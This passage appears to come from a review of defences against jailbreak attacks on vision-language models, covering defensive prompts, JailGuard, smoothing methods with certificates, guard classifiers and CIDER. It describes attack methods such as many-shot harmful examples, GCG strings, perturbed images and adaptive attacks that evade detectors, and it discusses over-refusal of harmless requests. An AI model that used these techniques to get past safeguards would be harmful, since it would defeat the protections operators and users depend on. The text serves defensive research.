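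The fixed prompt was far less effective when Long and colleagues put nearly the same words in the system prompt of LLaVA-1.5-13B. On MM-SafetyBench images that combined a picture with the key phrase, the share of attacks that the model refused rose only from 10% to 18%. Wang and colleagues' figures imply a rise from about 24% to 76% on the same model. Both groups counted refusal phrases, so the scoring method doesn't obviously explain the gap. The position of the text may explain it, because Wang and colleagues attached the prompt to the user's question. LLaVA may give less weight to a system prompt, as the recall experiment by Wu and colleagues also hints.

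### Prompts written for each input

AdaShield-A can warn only about dangers that resemble its stored examples. *RapGuard* (Jiang, Tan and Yue, 2024) instead has the VLM work out the danger itself. Its motivating example, an instance of case D, is a picture of alcoholic drinks with the request "Teach a kid to buy this drink".

RapGuard first lets the VLM answer normally, then asks it to judge whether its answer is safe. If so, the user gets that answer unchanged. If not, the VLM writes a rationale, a short analysis of the risks in the image and question together. The system turns this rationale into a defensive prompt, adds it to the question, and asks the VLM to answer again. The process takes two passes through the model if the first answer is judged safe and four if it isn't.

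On nine MM-SafetyBench scenarios, using images that combine a picture with a phrase, the share of harmless answers rose from 51.4% to 97.1%. AdaShield reached 85.9% in the same test. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers and checked them by hand, so the difference can't be a result of searching answers for refusal phrases.

The self-check protects usefulness. When every input got a rationale and a defensive prompt, MM-Vet scores fell from 33.2 to 29.0 for LLaVA-7B and from 50.0 to 45.0 for CogVLM. With the self-check, every score matched the undefended model's to the decimal. This could happen if the check flagged no MM-Vet answers, but few MM-Vet questions look dangerous, so the match is weak evidence about case C. The match also calls for caution because Jiang and colleagues may have copied the baseline instead of measuring it again. Their undefended scores for CogVLM and MiniGPT-v2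 equal those in *AdaShield* on every sub-test, although the two papers give different sizes for MiniGPT-v2.

RapGuard still relies on the VLM it protects to recognise danger. In case D, a model that misses the danger in its own answer will approve that answer and never write the rationale that might have exposed the problem. The alcohol example shows that the method can work on such an input, but MM-SafetyBench can't measure how often it does.

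*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a separate, more capable model, GPT-5-mini in the main tests, to classify the image and text into one or more of 45 categories. Each category has a rule about what to do, a rule about what not to do, and an action. For hacking, the VLM may teach good security practice but may not supply an exploit, and the action is to reframe the request as a safe one. For terrorism, the action is to block the request. Some inputs go to the VLM with guidance only. If several categories apply, the system takes the most restrictive action.

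Even when the action is "block", SHIELD sends the user's image and question to the VLM, along with the rules and the action, and the VLM is supposed to refuse. A stronger model has already done the perceiving and recognising, so SHIELD comes close to directly testing whether the VLM obeys.

The table shows the jailbreak rate without and with SHIELD, in percent, on 100 inputs from each set. In SIUO, the image and the question are each harmless but unsafe together, as in case D. The average also includes two sets not shown.

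| VLM | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SIUO | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66 → 62 | 69 → 55 | 87 → 75 | 68 → 56 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 74 → 74 | 81 → 48 | 86 → 59 | 71 → 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66 → 86 | 62 → 48 | 61 → 72 | 57 → 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78 → 81 | 60 → 56 | 78 → 72 | 63 → 61 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 13 → 21 | 7 → 12 | 6 → 12 | 6 → 12 |

Two of the five models became easier to jailbreak on average, so the results are not the consistent reduction that Ren and colleagues describe. Qwen2-VL got twenty points worse on FigStep, too large a change to be due to chance, and its refusals there fell from 21% to 9%. Its answers that were neither refusals nor harmful were meaningless or off target. Llama's meaningless or off-target answers fell from 73% to 36% on average, mostly because it began to refuse properly, but some became harmful answers.

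Ren and colleagues say that SHIELD reliably detects the unsafe content in FigStep. If so, the VLMs were answering requests that came with an explicit warning. Replacing the classifier with a cheaper one changed the overall failure rate by no more than two points, which also suggests that the failures come mainly from the VLM. An operator could avoid many of these failures by refusing requests in blocked categories without sending them to the VLM.

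The detailed rules may not help weak models much. LLaVA-1.5 had a jailbreak rate of 54% with a single general safety rule, 56% with the full system, and 71% with the category rules without an action. The category rules did help Llama, whose combined rate of harmful and meaningless answers fell from 56% with the general rule to 49%. Classification takes 1.2 to 2.7 seconds per input, depending on the classifier.

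For case C, SHIELD's general rule sensibly allows exact translation. But if the classifier classified the museum label as illegal manufacturing, the VLM would be instructed to refuse. All five test sets contain attacks, so they can't show how often that happens.

### Example refusals as evidence

An operator can also show the model how to behave through examples instead of giving it an order. Long and colleagues put six short exchanges in the system prompt, in matched pairs. In one pair, the assistant refuses to explain how to make a bomb and then explains how to make a cake. Adding the six exchanges raised the share of attacks that LLaVA-1.5-13B refused on MM-SafetyBench from 10% to 25%, compared with 18% for the AdaShield wording and 12% for a long safety policy.

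*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how safety instructions affect a model. It starts from an attack that uses the same mechanism in reverse, filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In this account, a safety-trained model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each example serves as evidence about which mode it should be in.

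Let λ be the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, and C the set of examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

log [ Pr(harmful | C) / Pr(safe | C) ] = log [ λ / (1 − λ) ] + Σ e_i,

where e_i is the logarithm of how much likelier example i is in the harmful mode than in the safe one. A compliant example has a positive e_i and a refusal a negative one. The chance of a harmful answer is then

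p_s + (p_h − p_s) · Pr(harmful | C),

where p_s and p_h are the chances of harm in the safe and harmful modes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training sets λ to 5%, so the log-odds of the harmful mode start at −2.94. Anyone who controls the prompt can then change them. Eight harmful examples that add 0.5 each raise the log-odds to 1.06, a probability of 74%. Five refusals that subtract 0.5 each then lower them to −1.44, or 19%.

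Zhang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in all seven models they attacked. With perturbed images and text, twelve harmful examples raised the ASR from 35.4% to 69.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 21.1% to 53.4% for GPT-5.4. More varied examples raised it further, as expected if repetitive examples provide less new evidence. A curve fitted to some of the results predicted the rest with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

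That is good evidence that examples add up roughly as the formula requires, but weaker evidence for two distinct modes, since a single gradual tendency to comply would produce a similar curve. Zhang and colleagues also clustered the model's internal states and found that two clusters fitted better than one, three or four. But those states came from prompts with different mixtures of examples, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

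Adding eight safe examples to every prompt lowered average scores on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2-billion-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a small classifier built on CLIP to estimate the risk of each input. The system passes low-risk inputs through unchanged, refuses very high-risk ones immediately, and inserts five safe examples just before the question for those in between. It learns the two risk thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the error on harmless questions and the failure to give a safe answer to harmful ones.

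Against eight harmful examples with perturbed images, Qwen3-VL-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.7% without a defence and 25.6% with the gated defence. AdaShield lowered the ASR to 36.4%, and ECSO, which can replace an image with a description in words, lowered it to 31.3%. The gated defence also kept the ordinary score at 71.5, higher than with AdaShield or ECSO. AdaShield's result is somewhat relevant to case B because it suggests that safety instructions can help against perturbed images, even though Wang and colleagues didn't design them for that. On FigStep, the ASR was 7.5% with the gated defence, slightly lower than the 8.5% with AdaShield.

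The safe examples lowered the ASR more than the immediate refusals did. The ASR was 34.9% with only the examples and 46.8% with only the refusals. But about three quarters of the attacks fell in the middle band and received examples, and roughly a third of those still succeeded. In a separate test, the classifier missed only 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. An operator might therefore do better to refuse everything the classifier flags, provided that harmless requests in practice are as easy to classify as those in the test, which museum labels may not be. An attacker who also optimised the input to fool the classifier pushed the ASR back up to 46.8%.

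The extra delay ranged from 9.4% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to 17.6% for the smallest one. The classifier takes about the same time whichever model it protects, so the percentage delay is smaller for slower VLMs.

### Refusing more, or telling the difference

A defence can raise the refusal rate on attacks in two ways. It can make the model more reluctant to answer requests in general, which Long and colleagues call a safety shift. Or it can help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which they call harmfulness discrimination.

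Safety shift and discrimination are both calculated from the probability that a VLM answers "refuse" when asked whether it would comply with a request or refuse it. Each VLM is asked twice, with the two options swapped the second time, and the results are averaged because models tend to favour one label. The safety shift is the change in the average refusal probability when the defence is on, calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. Discrimination is the change in the distance between the distributions of refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless requests.

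Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A defence that raises these rates to 60% and 40% makes the model more cautious, but the gap between them is still 20 percentage points. A defence that changes them to 50% and 5% blocks fewer attacks than the first, but it separates harmful requests from harmless ones much better, with a gap of 45 points.

Adding safety instructions, policies or example refusals to the prompt mainly made models more likely to refuse all requests, whether harmful or benign. Having the VLM first describe the image or state the user's intention, then answer with that text in its context, widened the gap between its refusals of harmful and benign requests. The same pattern appeared in LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral.

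The models' actual answers show a shift towards refusal more clearly than an improved ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Long and colleagues used MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look alarming, as in case C, along with truly harmful ones. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AdaShield wording raised refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 47%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell from 96% to 92%. That is a reasonable trade-off for a model that initially refused so few harmful requests. Stating the user's intention first kept the share of harmless requests answered at 97%, but refusals of harmful ones fell to 26%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it improved both figures, by six and two points.

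Part of the discrepancy comes from how refusal was measured. The models chose refusal more often when asked whether to refuse a request than when they had to answer it, and adding a defence widened this gap. Across defences, the two measures correlated only moderately (0.59). A VLM that would label a request as one to refuse, but then answers it, has identified the harm but failed to follow the safety instruction, and stronger wording in the prompt can't guarantee that it will comply.

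## Detecting jailbreaks by altering the input and comparing the answers

Defensive prompts depend on the model following them. JailGuard (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for attacks without giving the model new instructions. It makes several slightly altered copies of an input, collects the model's answer to each, and treats large differences between the answers as a sign of attack.

These defences assume that attacks are fragile. An attacker usually finds a working input through a long search or by assembling an elaborate template, and a small change can stop it from working. The model may then refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, or answer off topic. The answer to a harmless question about a photograph does not depend on such exact details, so blurring the photograph a little should barely affect it.

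JailGuard acts on the input (operation I) because it blocks suspected attacks before the user gets an answer, but it has to query the VLM several times for every input.

### From eight answers to one decision

The procedure has seven steps:

1. A mutator, an operation that slightly alters an input, produces each of N variants. The default is N = 8.
2. The VLM answers every variant, which gives answers r_1 … r_N.
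3. If all N answers contain refusal phrases, JailGuard labels the input an attack and skips the remaining steps.
4. Otherwise it turns each answer r_i into a vector v_i, the average of the vectors that a standard language library assigns to its words.
5. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair, S_ij = cos(v_i, v_j), and divides each row of the resulting table by its sum, so that Q_i(k) = S_ik / Σ_k S_ik. Row i then has the form of a probability distribution and describes how answer i resembles each of the others.
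6. It compares every pair of rows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) log[Q_i(k) / Q_j(k)], which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
7. If any D_ij reaches the threshold, 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text, JailGuard labels the input an attack.

The rule in step 3 covers a case that would be misclassified using divergence alone. If every alteration breaks the attack, the VLM gives eight similarly worded refusals, so the answers agree as closely as they would for a harmless request.

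An invented example with three answers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the first two nearly agree and the third differs, so that the rows of similarities are (1, 0.95, 0.5), (0.95, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). The rows sum to 2.45, 2.45 and 2. Dividing by these sums gives

Q_1 = (0.408, 0.388, 0.204), Q_2 = (0.388, 0.408, 0.204), Q_3 = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

With natural logarithms, the divergences from the first row are

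D_12 = 0.408 log(0.408/0.388) + 0.388 log(0.388/0.408) ≈ 0.001,

D_13 = 0.408 log(0.408/0.25) + 0.388 log(0.388/0.25) + 0.204 log(0.204/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

The second value is far above 0.025, so the input counts as an attack.

A single answer out of eight can trigger an alarm if it differs enough from the others. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.8 to them, the largest divergence is about 0.012 and the input passes. At a similarity of 0.7, the largest divergence is about 0.03, which triggers an alarm. The method is deliberately this sensitive because an attack may survive most of the alterations and fail on only one.

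JailGuard has ten mutators for images:

- Four change the geometry: a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a rotation by a random angle of up to 180 degrees, and a crop followed by resizing.
- One covers a random spot with a small black mask.
- Five change the pixel values: Gaussian blur, conversion to greyscale, random shifts in brightness and hue, solarisation (which inverts pixels above a random brightness) and posterisation (which reduces the number of colour levels).

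By default, the defence randomly rotates (probability 0.34), blurs (0.45) or posterises (0.21) each variant. Zhang and colleagues chose these probabilities with an optimisation program because each alteration on its own tended to work best against particular attacks.

### Results on images

The image test used MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, with 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. Of the attacks, 200 were perturbed images. The other 200 were images from MM-SafetyBench that contained written words, 100 on a blank background and 100 with a generated picture. Every attack had succeeded against the undefended model.

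The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) | Correct alarms if 1% of inputs are attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default mix | 82.90 | 74.00 | 88.25 | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| JailGuard, greyscale only | 81.10 | 76.18 | 76.75 | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| JailGuard, brightness and hue only | 76.90 | 69.07 | 76.50 | 22.8 | 3.3 |
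| Best baseline (self-check from ECSO) | 70.70 | 82.42 | 34.00 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

With the default mix, JailGuard had a recall of 88.25%, meaning that it caught 353 of the 400 attacks. Its precision was 74%, meaning that 74% of its alarms were correct. It therefore raised 477 alarms, of which 124 were false, so it wrongly flagged 20.7% of the 600 harmless inputs.

This false-alarm rate is a more serious problem than the test results suggest, because 40% of the test inputs are attacks. If attacks made up 1% of real traffic, then among 10,000 inputs JailGuard would catch about 88 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 2,046 of the 9,900 harmless inputs. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.9%.

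The detectors' ranking by accuracy would also change if 1% of inputs were attacks. JailGuard's accuracy would be about 79% and the baseline's about 95%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%. An operator could still use JailGuard to choose inputs for a more careful check, but blocking everything it flags would make the VLM very annoying to use.

The published figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold and the mix of mutators on 70% of the data and then reported results on the whole set. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole advantage over the baseline, since there were few settings to tune and each of the ten mutators beat the baseline when used alone. But it could easily explain why the default mix did 1.8 points better than greyscale alone.

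The harmless inputs came from the training data of LLaVA and of MiniGPT-4 itself. A model may answer questions like those it saw in training more consistently than unfamiliar ones, so the false-alarm rate on real traffic could be higher still.

Two later comparisons were less favourable to JailGuard. Both report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *JailDAM* (2025), a version of JailGuard using a 13-billion-parameter model generally scored below 0.6, although it reached about 0.8 on JailBreakV. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three VLMs against five attacks and found that detectors that use a model's internal signals generally had a higher average AUROC than JailGuard and two others that don't. Both papers promote a rival detector,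 and Zhang and colleagues advise tuning the mutators for each system. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the low scores. Weng and colleagues also compare JailGuard with other defences in *MMJ-Bench*.

### Where fragility is a poor guide

JailGuard can raise a false alarm when a harmless request has no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for names for a friendly group on Telegram. The model suggests different names each time, so JailGuard flags the request. Requests for poems or gift ideas would presumably have the same problem.

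Even a factual question can cause a false alarm. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model answered over 70% of the variants with nearly the same sentence. With more variants, a few answers made the same point in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11. The averaged word vectors evidently vary with wording as well as meaning.

This is why adding variants eventually lowers accuracy. The number of ordered pairs to compare rises from 56 with eight variants to 992 with 32, and a single large value is enough to trigger an alarm. On a sample of 200 image inputs, recall rose from 60% with two variants to 100% with 32. But for most mutators, accuracy peaked between six and fourteen variants and then fell.

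The opposite error occurs with requests near the edge of what the model refuses. One attack in the text set asks, on behalf of a story writer, how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model treats this as an ordinary question and answers every variant in much the same way, so the input passes. Case D, a photograph of a bloodstained knife with a question about cleaning, could pass for the same reason. If the model treats it as harmless, it will give eight similar sets of cleaning tips. JailGuard can detect attacks that narrowly overcome the model's refusal, but it can miss requests that the model would not have refused in the first place.

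Case A, a harmful request written in an image, is harder to predict. A blurred or posterised sentence may remain readable, and the model would then comply every time. On MiniGPT-4, however, JailGuard missed 47 attacks in total, so it caught at least 153 of the 200 images with written words (76.5%), even if all 47 misses were of this kind. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the model could read each altered image. A VLM that reads blurred and rotated text better than MiniGPT-4 might give more consistent answers, making these attacks harder to detect.

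Rotation probably helps against jailbreaks written as text in an image, but it can also make harmless documents harder to read. With the default mix, the chance that at least one of eight variants is rotated is 1 − 0.66^8, or about 96%. If a user asks for a translation of a museum label and the model misreads a rotated variant, that translation will differ from those of the unrotated variants, and JailGuard may flag a harmless request.

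On the other hand, JailGuard doesn't flag an input just because it contains alarming words, which should help in case C. In the text tests, other detectors blocked a request for code that imitates a "fake chatbot", apparently because of the word *fake*. JailGuard's divergences for it were between 0.002 and 0.013, below the threshold for text. But this depends on the model answering consistently. If a model refuses to translate the label 5% of the time, independently for each variant, the chance of at least one refusal among eight variants is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. A refusal differs enough from a translation to cause an alarm, so JailGuard can make occasional over-refusal frequent.

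Zhang and colleagues attribute most errors to the random choice of mutators, because at least one of the available mutators would have classified the input correctly if used alone. They calculate that always choosing the right one would raise accuracy on images to 98.20%. But an operator could not know which mutator was right without already knowing whether the input was an attack, so this figure is a poor guide to what better engineering could achieve.

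### The adaptive test and the cost

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard against an adaptive attacker once, using only text. Two of JailGuard's text mutators make heavier changes to sentences with many frequently repeated words, which are common in jailbreak templates. The attacker put harmless text with many repeated words before the attack to divert these changes. On 200 attacks against GPT-3.5, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 84.0% with one mutator and from 84.0% to 82.5% with the other.

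Those are small losses, but the attacker was only trying to mislead the choice of sentences. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a more direct attack on JailGuard, which would optimise an image until it worked whether it was rotated, blurred or posterised. The answers might then agree, and JailGuard's premise that a jailbreak produces differing answers would fail.

The system needs eight answers to each input before it can decide whether the input is a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues report that checking a text input takes 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, or about one US cent at the GPT-3.5 prices of the time. Running all the variants in one batch takes one to two seconds, but on MiniGPT-4 it needs about 25% more memory than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using four to six variants when resources are limited.

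### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing methods also alter the input several times, but they take a vote. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), introduced for text models, uses a judge to label the answer to each altered prompt as a jailbreak or not. It then returns a random answer from the majority. The vote is about harm, so eight different but harmless lists of group names cause no difficulty.

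A majority vote can be wrong, however. In one of JailGuard's examples, an attack failed on only one of eight altered prompts. SmoothLLM's vote let it through, whereas JailGuard could treat the single refusal as evidence of an attack.

SmoothLLM randomly inserts or replaces a small percentage of the prompt's characters. The GCG attack adds an optimised string of odd characters to a harmful request. Its ASR was 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but fell below 1% on both when SmoothLLM replaced characters at random in more than six copies of the prompt. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, is less sensitive to these changes, and SmoothLLM only halved its ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4.

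Altered text is also harder for the model to use. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this as a poor trade-off and looks for alterations that preserve the prompt's meaning.

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to images with SmoothVLM. It defends against adversarial patches, which are optimised pixels confined to one part of an image, like a sticker on a photographed object. SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image, sets a random share of all the pixels in each copy to zero, and takes a majority vote. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with 300 patched images, using only attacks that had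 succeeded without a defence. With ten copies, the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

The vote uses a language model to decide whether each answer matches the attacker's target text. An operator wouldn't know that text and would need a more general judge, and such judges make errors.

Sun and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the masking. The attacker optimised the patch to work on average over many random masks, but failed to reach the required loss in 8,000 steps, and the resulting patches rarely worked. This is a more relevant adaptive test than JailGuard's, although a better optimiser or a larger budget might produce patches that work more often. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image, the usual form of case B.

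*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defends against those whole-image perturbations. It adds random noise to nine copies of the image and keeps a tenth unchanged. It then sorts the ten answers into two clusters by meaning and returns the most central answer in the larger cluster, so it does not need to judge whether an answer is harmful. The researchers tested it with harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench and a single optimised image for each VLM. Average ASR fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.45% to 1.83% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method relies on most noisy copies giving clean answers. LLaVA's remaining 23.5% suggests that the attack often survived the noise in enough copies to form the larger cluster.

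### What the certificates guarantee

Some smoothing methods come with a certificate, a proof that the defence will succeed with at least a stated probability or against every change up to a stated size. SmoothLLM's certificate starts from α, the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. With N independent copies and a majority vote in which ties favour the defence, the probability of a successful defence is

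DSP = Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^{N−t},

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a DSP of 99.4%, but an α of 40% gives only 37%. Voting makes a good chance better and a poor chance slightly worse, so everything depends on α.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is k-unstable: it fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and works otherwise. They call this a simplifying assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it and found that attack success declines gradually instead. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

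ASR(k) = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

On this curve, 15% of attacks survive two changed characters and 4.4% survive six. However many characters change, the rate never falls below 1.3%.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still works after k or more changes with probability at most ε. In their example, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string. At least six of the changes fall in that string about 97% of the time. With ε = 5%, α is at least about 0.95 × 0.97, or 92%, which is more than enough for a vote over ten copies.

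The calculation is sound, but ε comes from attacks the researchers have already measured. If an attacker finds a string that better withstands alteration, the true ε is higher and the certificate no longer applies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted curves may not carry over to other models or attacks, and they tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters.

SmoothVLM's certificate has the same form. It assumes that a patch fails with probability at least 1 − ε once a share q of its pixels is masked, and that masking the rest of the image lowers this probability by at most μ. If each pixel is masked with probability p and the patch has n pixels, then

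α ≥ (1 − ε − μ) · Pr(at least qn patch pixels are masked).

For this to be useful, the operator has to mask more than the share q. If a patch of 32 by 32 pixels fails once 10% of it is masked, masking 10% of the image covers enough of the patch only about half the time, so the bound on α is below one half and the vote guarantees very little. Masking 12% of the image covers enough about 97% of the time. But an operator who doesn't know how much masking a patch can withstand has no sure way to choose p.

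Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, offer a certificate that doesn't assume fragile attacks. They keep the typed question fixed, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, and have a judge label each answer harmful or harmless. Let p be a lower bound, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, on the probability that the answer to a noisy copy is harmless. If p exceeds one half, no change to the image smaller than

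R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the majority verdict from harmless to harmful. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The result holds for every perturbation within that radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The radius is small, though. With σ = 0.5, the value Seferis and colleagues used, and p = 99%, R is 1.16. Suppose an image is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is already a change of 1.52. The changed image could still be harmless, but the certificate doesn't cover it. Writing a harmful request across a picture, as in case A, changes the pixels far more.

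The guarantee also depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues prove that it holds despite judging errors as long as the error rate is below one half, but their proof assumes the same error rate for harmful and harmless answers. Suppose a judge misses 40% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 63% of them harmless, and the system will wrongly certify that most answers are harmless.

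In tests on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests and perturbed images, only some inputs received a certificate. For one of the four requests whose results Seferis and colleagues plot, most noisy copies led to harmful answers, so there was no harmless majority to certify. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Using 100 copies gave about half the certified radius obtainable with 10,000. The typed question stays fixed throughout, so a reworded question needs a new certificate even if the image is the same.

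## Detecting harmful inputs with classifiers and internal signals

JailGuard and the smoothing defences need several answers to each input. A detector can instead examine the input before the VLM generates anything. Some detectors look for harmful content, such as a request for a weapon. Others look for signs of manipulation, where someone has engineered the input to change the VLM's behaviour.

In case B, the panda photograph with optimised pixels, a content classifier given only the image passes it, while a manipulation detector can flag the altered pixels. The museum label about a bomb in case C has not been manipulated, so a manipulation detector should pass it, but a content classifier may flag the word *bomb*. In case D, the bloodstained knife and the question about cleaning are both unaltered, so a manipulation detector has nothing to find. Only a content classifier that processes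 the image and the question together can catch the request.

### Guard models for images

A guard model for images can judge the picture alone or together with the question. This approach relies on a separate model learning from labelled examples to recognise harm in new inputs. An attack that weakens the VLM's refusals may not affect the guard, although an attacker can target the guard too.

LlavaGuard is a VLM fine-tuned for this job. According to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), version 1.2 was trained on 5,500 human-labelled samples in nine risk categories and gives an explanation with each verdict. It checks images, not image-text pairs, so it does not cover case D. On three collections of jailbreaks, *JailDAM* reports an AUROC of 0.76 for a 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard and 0.38 for a 13-billion-parameter one, which is worse than chance. That test used a general prompt with 13 categories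 and allowed only the answers "safe" and "unsafe", which may have disadvantaged LlavaGuard.

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained a guard to reason before giving a verdict. They started from Qwen2.5-VL and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 123,000 labelled samples: about 64,000 of text, 13,000 of images and 46,000 of images with text.
2. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning for each sample. It received the correct label in advance, so it was justifying a known verdict.
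3. The guard learned to reproduce the reasoning and the label.
4. They ran the trained guard four times on each sample and kept the samples that it got wrong every time. Reinforcement learning on these hard samples then rewarded correct labels.

They also made new training samples by joining two existing ones, text with text and image with image. The joined sample counts as harmful if either original was harmful. This teaches the guard to find a harmful item among harmless ones, but it doesn't teach it to recognise case D, because the rule labels any combination of two harmless samples as harmless.

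The table shows how well several classifiers recognised harmful inputs. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so 100% is perfect.

| Classifier | F1 on images alone (%) | F1 on images with text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 70.84 | 85.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, prompted to act as a guard | 43.88 | 66.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 44.39 | 63.00 |
| Azure Content Safety API | 26.42 | 43.64 |
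| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.48 | 54.86 |

GuardReasoner-VL had an advantage because its test data came from the same sources as its training data. The image test used a 20% share held out from the collections that supplied its training images, and the paired test came from SPA-VL, a dataset of questions about images that also supplied its paired training data. The test images include hateful memes and other unsafe pictures, so the first column measures recognition of harmful content and is weak evidence about jailbreak detection. Llama Guard probably scored near zero there because it was trained on conversations that include a request.

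The OpenAI and Azure rows are outside measurements of commercial services, and they don't include the share of harmless photographs that each service blocks. Operators need that figure most, because the large majority of inputs are harmless, and it can't be calculated from F1 alone. A service with an F1 of 63% could catch every harmful input but raise false alarms more than half the time it flags something, or it could raise no false alarms but miss 54% of harmful inputs.

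Reasoning also takes time. The 7-billion-parameter guard generates about 208 tokens per verdict. A version trained to be brief generates 180, and its average F1 across all tests is about one point lower.

Newer open guards include Llama Guard 4, which Meta adapted from its Llama 4 Scout model to handle text and mixed text-and-image prompts (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard, ProGuard and LLaVAShield among its comparisons. *SafeAtlas-VL* uses a different threshold for each benchmark to turn a continuous risk score into a verdict. An operator with mixed traffic couldn't do that, so the benchmark results may somewhat overstate performance in deployment. *SingGuard* (2026) tests whether a guard changes its verdict on the same content when the operator changes the rules. A guard that can do this could be shared by a medical service and a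 children's service.

An attacker can also make guards label safe inputs as unsafe. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* tests such an attack on guards including Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard and ShieldVLM. ShieldVLM is relevant to case D because it was trained on 4,200 samples to detect harm that emerges only from the image and text together.

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) addresses such combinations by converting the image into text. Separate tools pick out the image's foreground, its most and least prominent regions, and any writing. GPT-4o describes the picture, and the VLM receives the descriptions with the user's question and an instruction to refuse if the whole looks harmful. The paper reports an ASR below 1.70% for MiniGPT-4 on MM-SafetyBench. As with any defensive prompt, the final decision still depends on the VLM judging the input correctly and following the instruction.

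### CIDER: similarity before and after denoising

Xu and colleagues' detector, CIDER, checks images for manipulated pixels. Its premise is that optimising an image to support a harmful request moves the image's vector closer to the request's vector. Removing noise from the image should undo some of that movement, but should leave an unaltered photograph about as similar to the request as it was before.

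CIDER uses LLaVA-1.5's encoders to turn the typed request into a vector t and the image into a vector v_0. A diffusion model then denoises the image in 350 steps, and CIDER computes a new vector v_k after every 50. It refuses the input if, for any of these,

cos(t, v_0) − cos(t, v_k) > τ.

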